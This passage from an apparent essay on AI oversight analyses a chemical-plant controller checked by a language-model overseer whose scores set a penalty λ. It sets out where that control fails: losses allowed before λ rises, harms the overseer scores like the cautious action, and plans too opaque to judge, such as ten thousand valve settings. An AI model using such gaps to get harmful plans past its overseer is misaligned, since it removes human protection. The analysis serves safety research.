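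The chemical plant's controller doesn't have to model people, even if its overseers know a great deal about them. An overseer that read "scrubber off" could recognize that anyone in the hall would die. The scores affect only which plan goes ahead, so the controller doesn't have to learn from them. This avoids some of the leakage that Shah expected from ordinary feedback on a system's reasoning.

The guarantee is much less suitable for deaths than for ethical lapses in a game. It limits how often harm occurs over the long run, and λ rises only after harm happens. Even with a target of zero, the proof allows some losses at the beginning. If λ starts at 0, η is 0.3 and the agent becomes safe when λ reaches 0.6, the bound allows up to three losses. The paper acknowledges that its method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommends monitoring individual actions separately.

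The proof also assumes that the cautious action does no harm, which is false for a reactor that poisons the hall when left alone. And it assumes that the overseers score every other action differently from the cautious one. Suppose gassing the hall earns 2 extra points. If the overseers' scores for it differ from those for the cautious action by a total of 0.5, a λ of 4 is enough to prevent it. If they differ by 0.01, λ has to be 200. If they don't differ, no λ will prevent it.

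Language models can serve as overseers because they learn from so much human writing, which gives them detailed information about what people need and how they die. The leading AI systems all learn this way, so they do model people, whatever other dangers they bring. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) gives related evidence that agents trained by trial and error pick up human preferences when their environment includes real or simulated people, but not otherwise.

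Protecting unmodeled people is therefore mostly a problem for specialized optimizers, such as controllers for plants and power grids or programs that search for new chemical processes. Pairing such an optimizer with an overseer that knows about people is probably the most practical way to keep that knowledge out of the optimizer. This works only if the overseer can understand the optimizer's plan. An overseer can easily understand the instruction "scrubber off", but it may not understand a list of ten thousand valve settings with the same effect.
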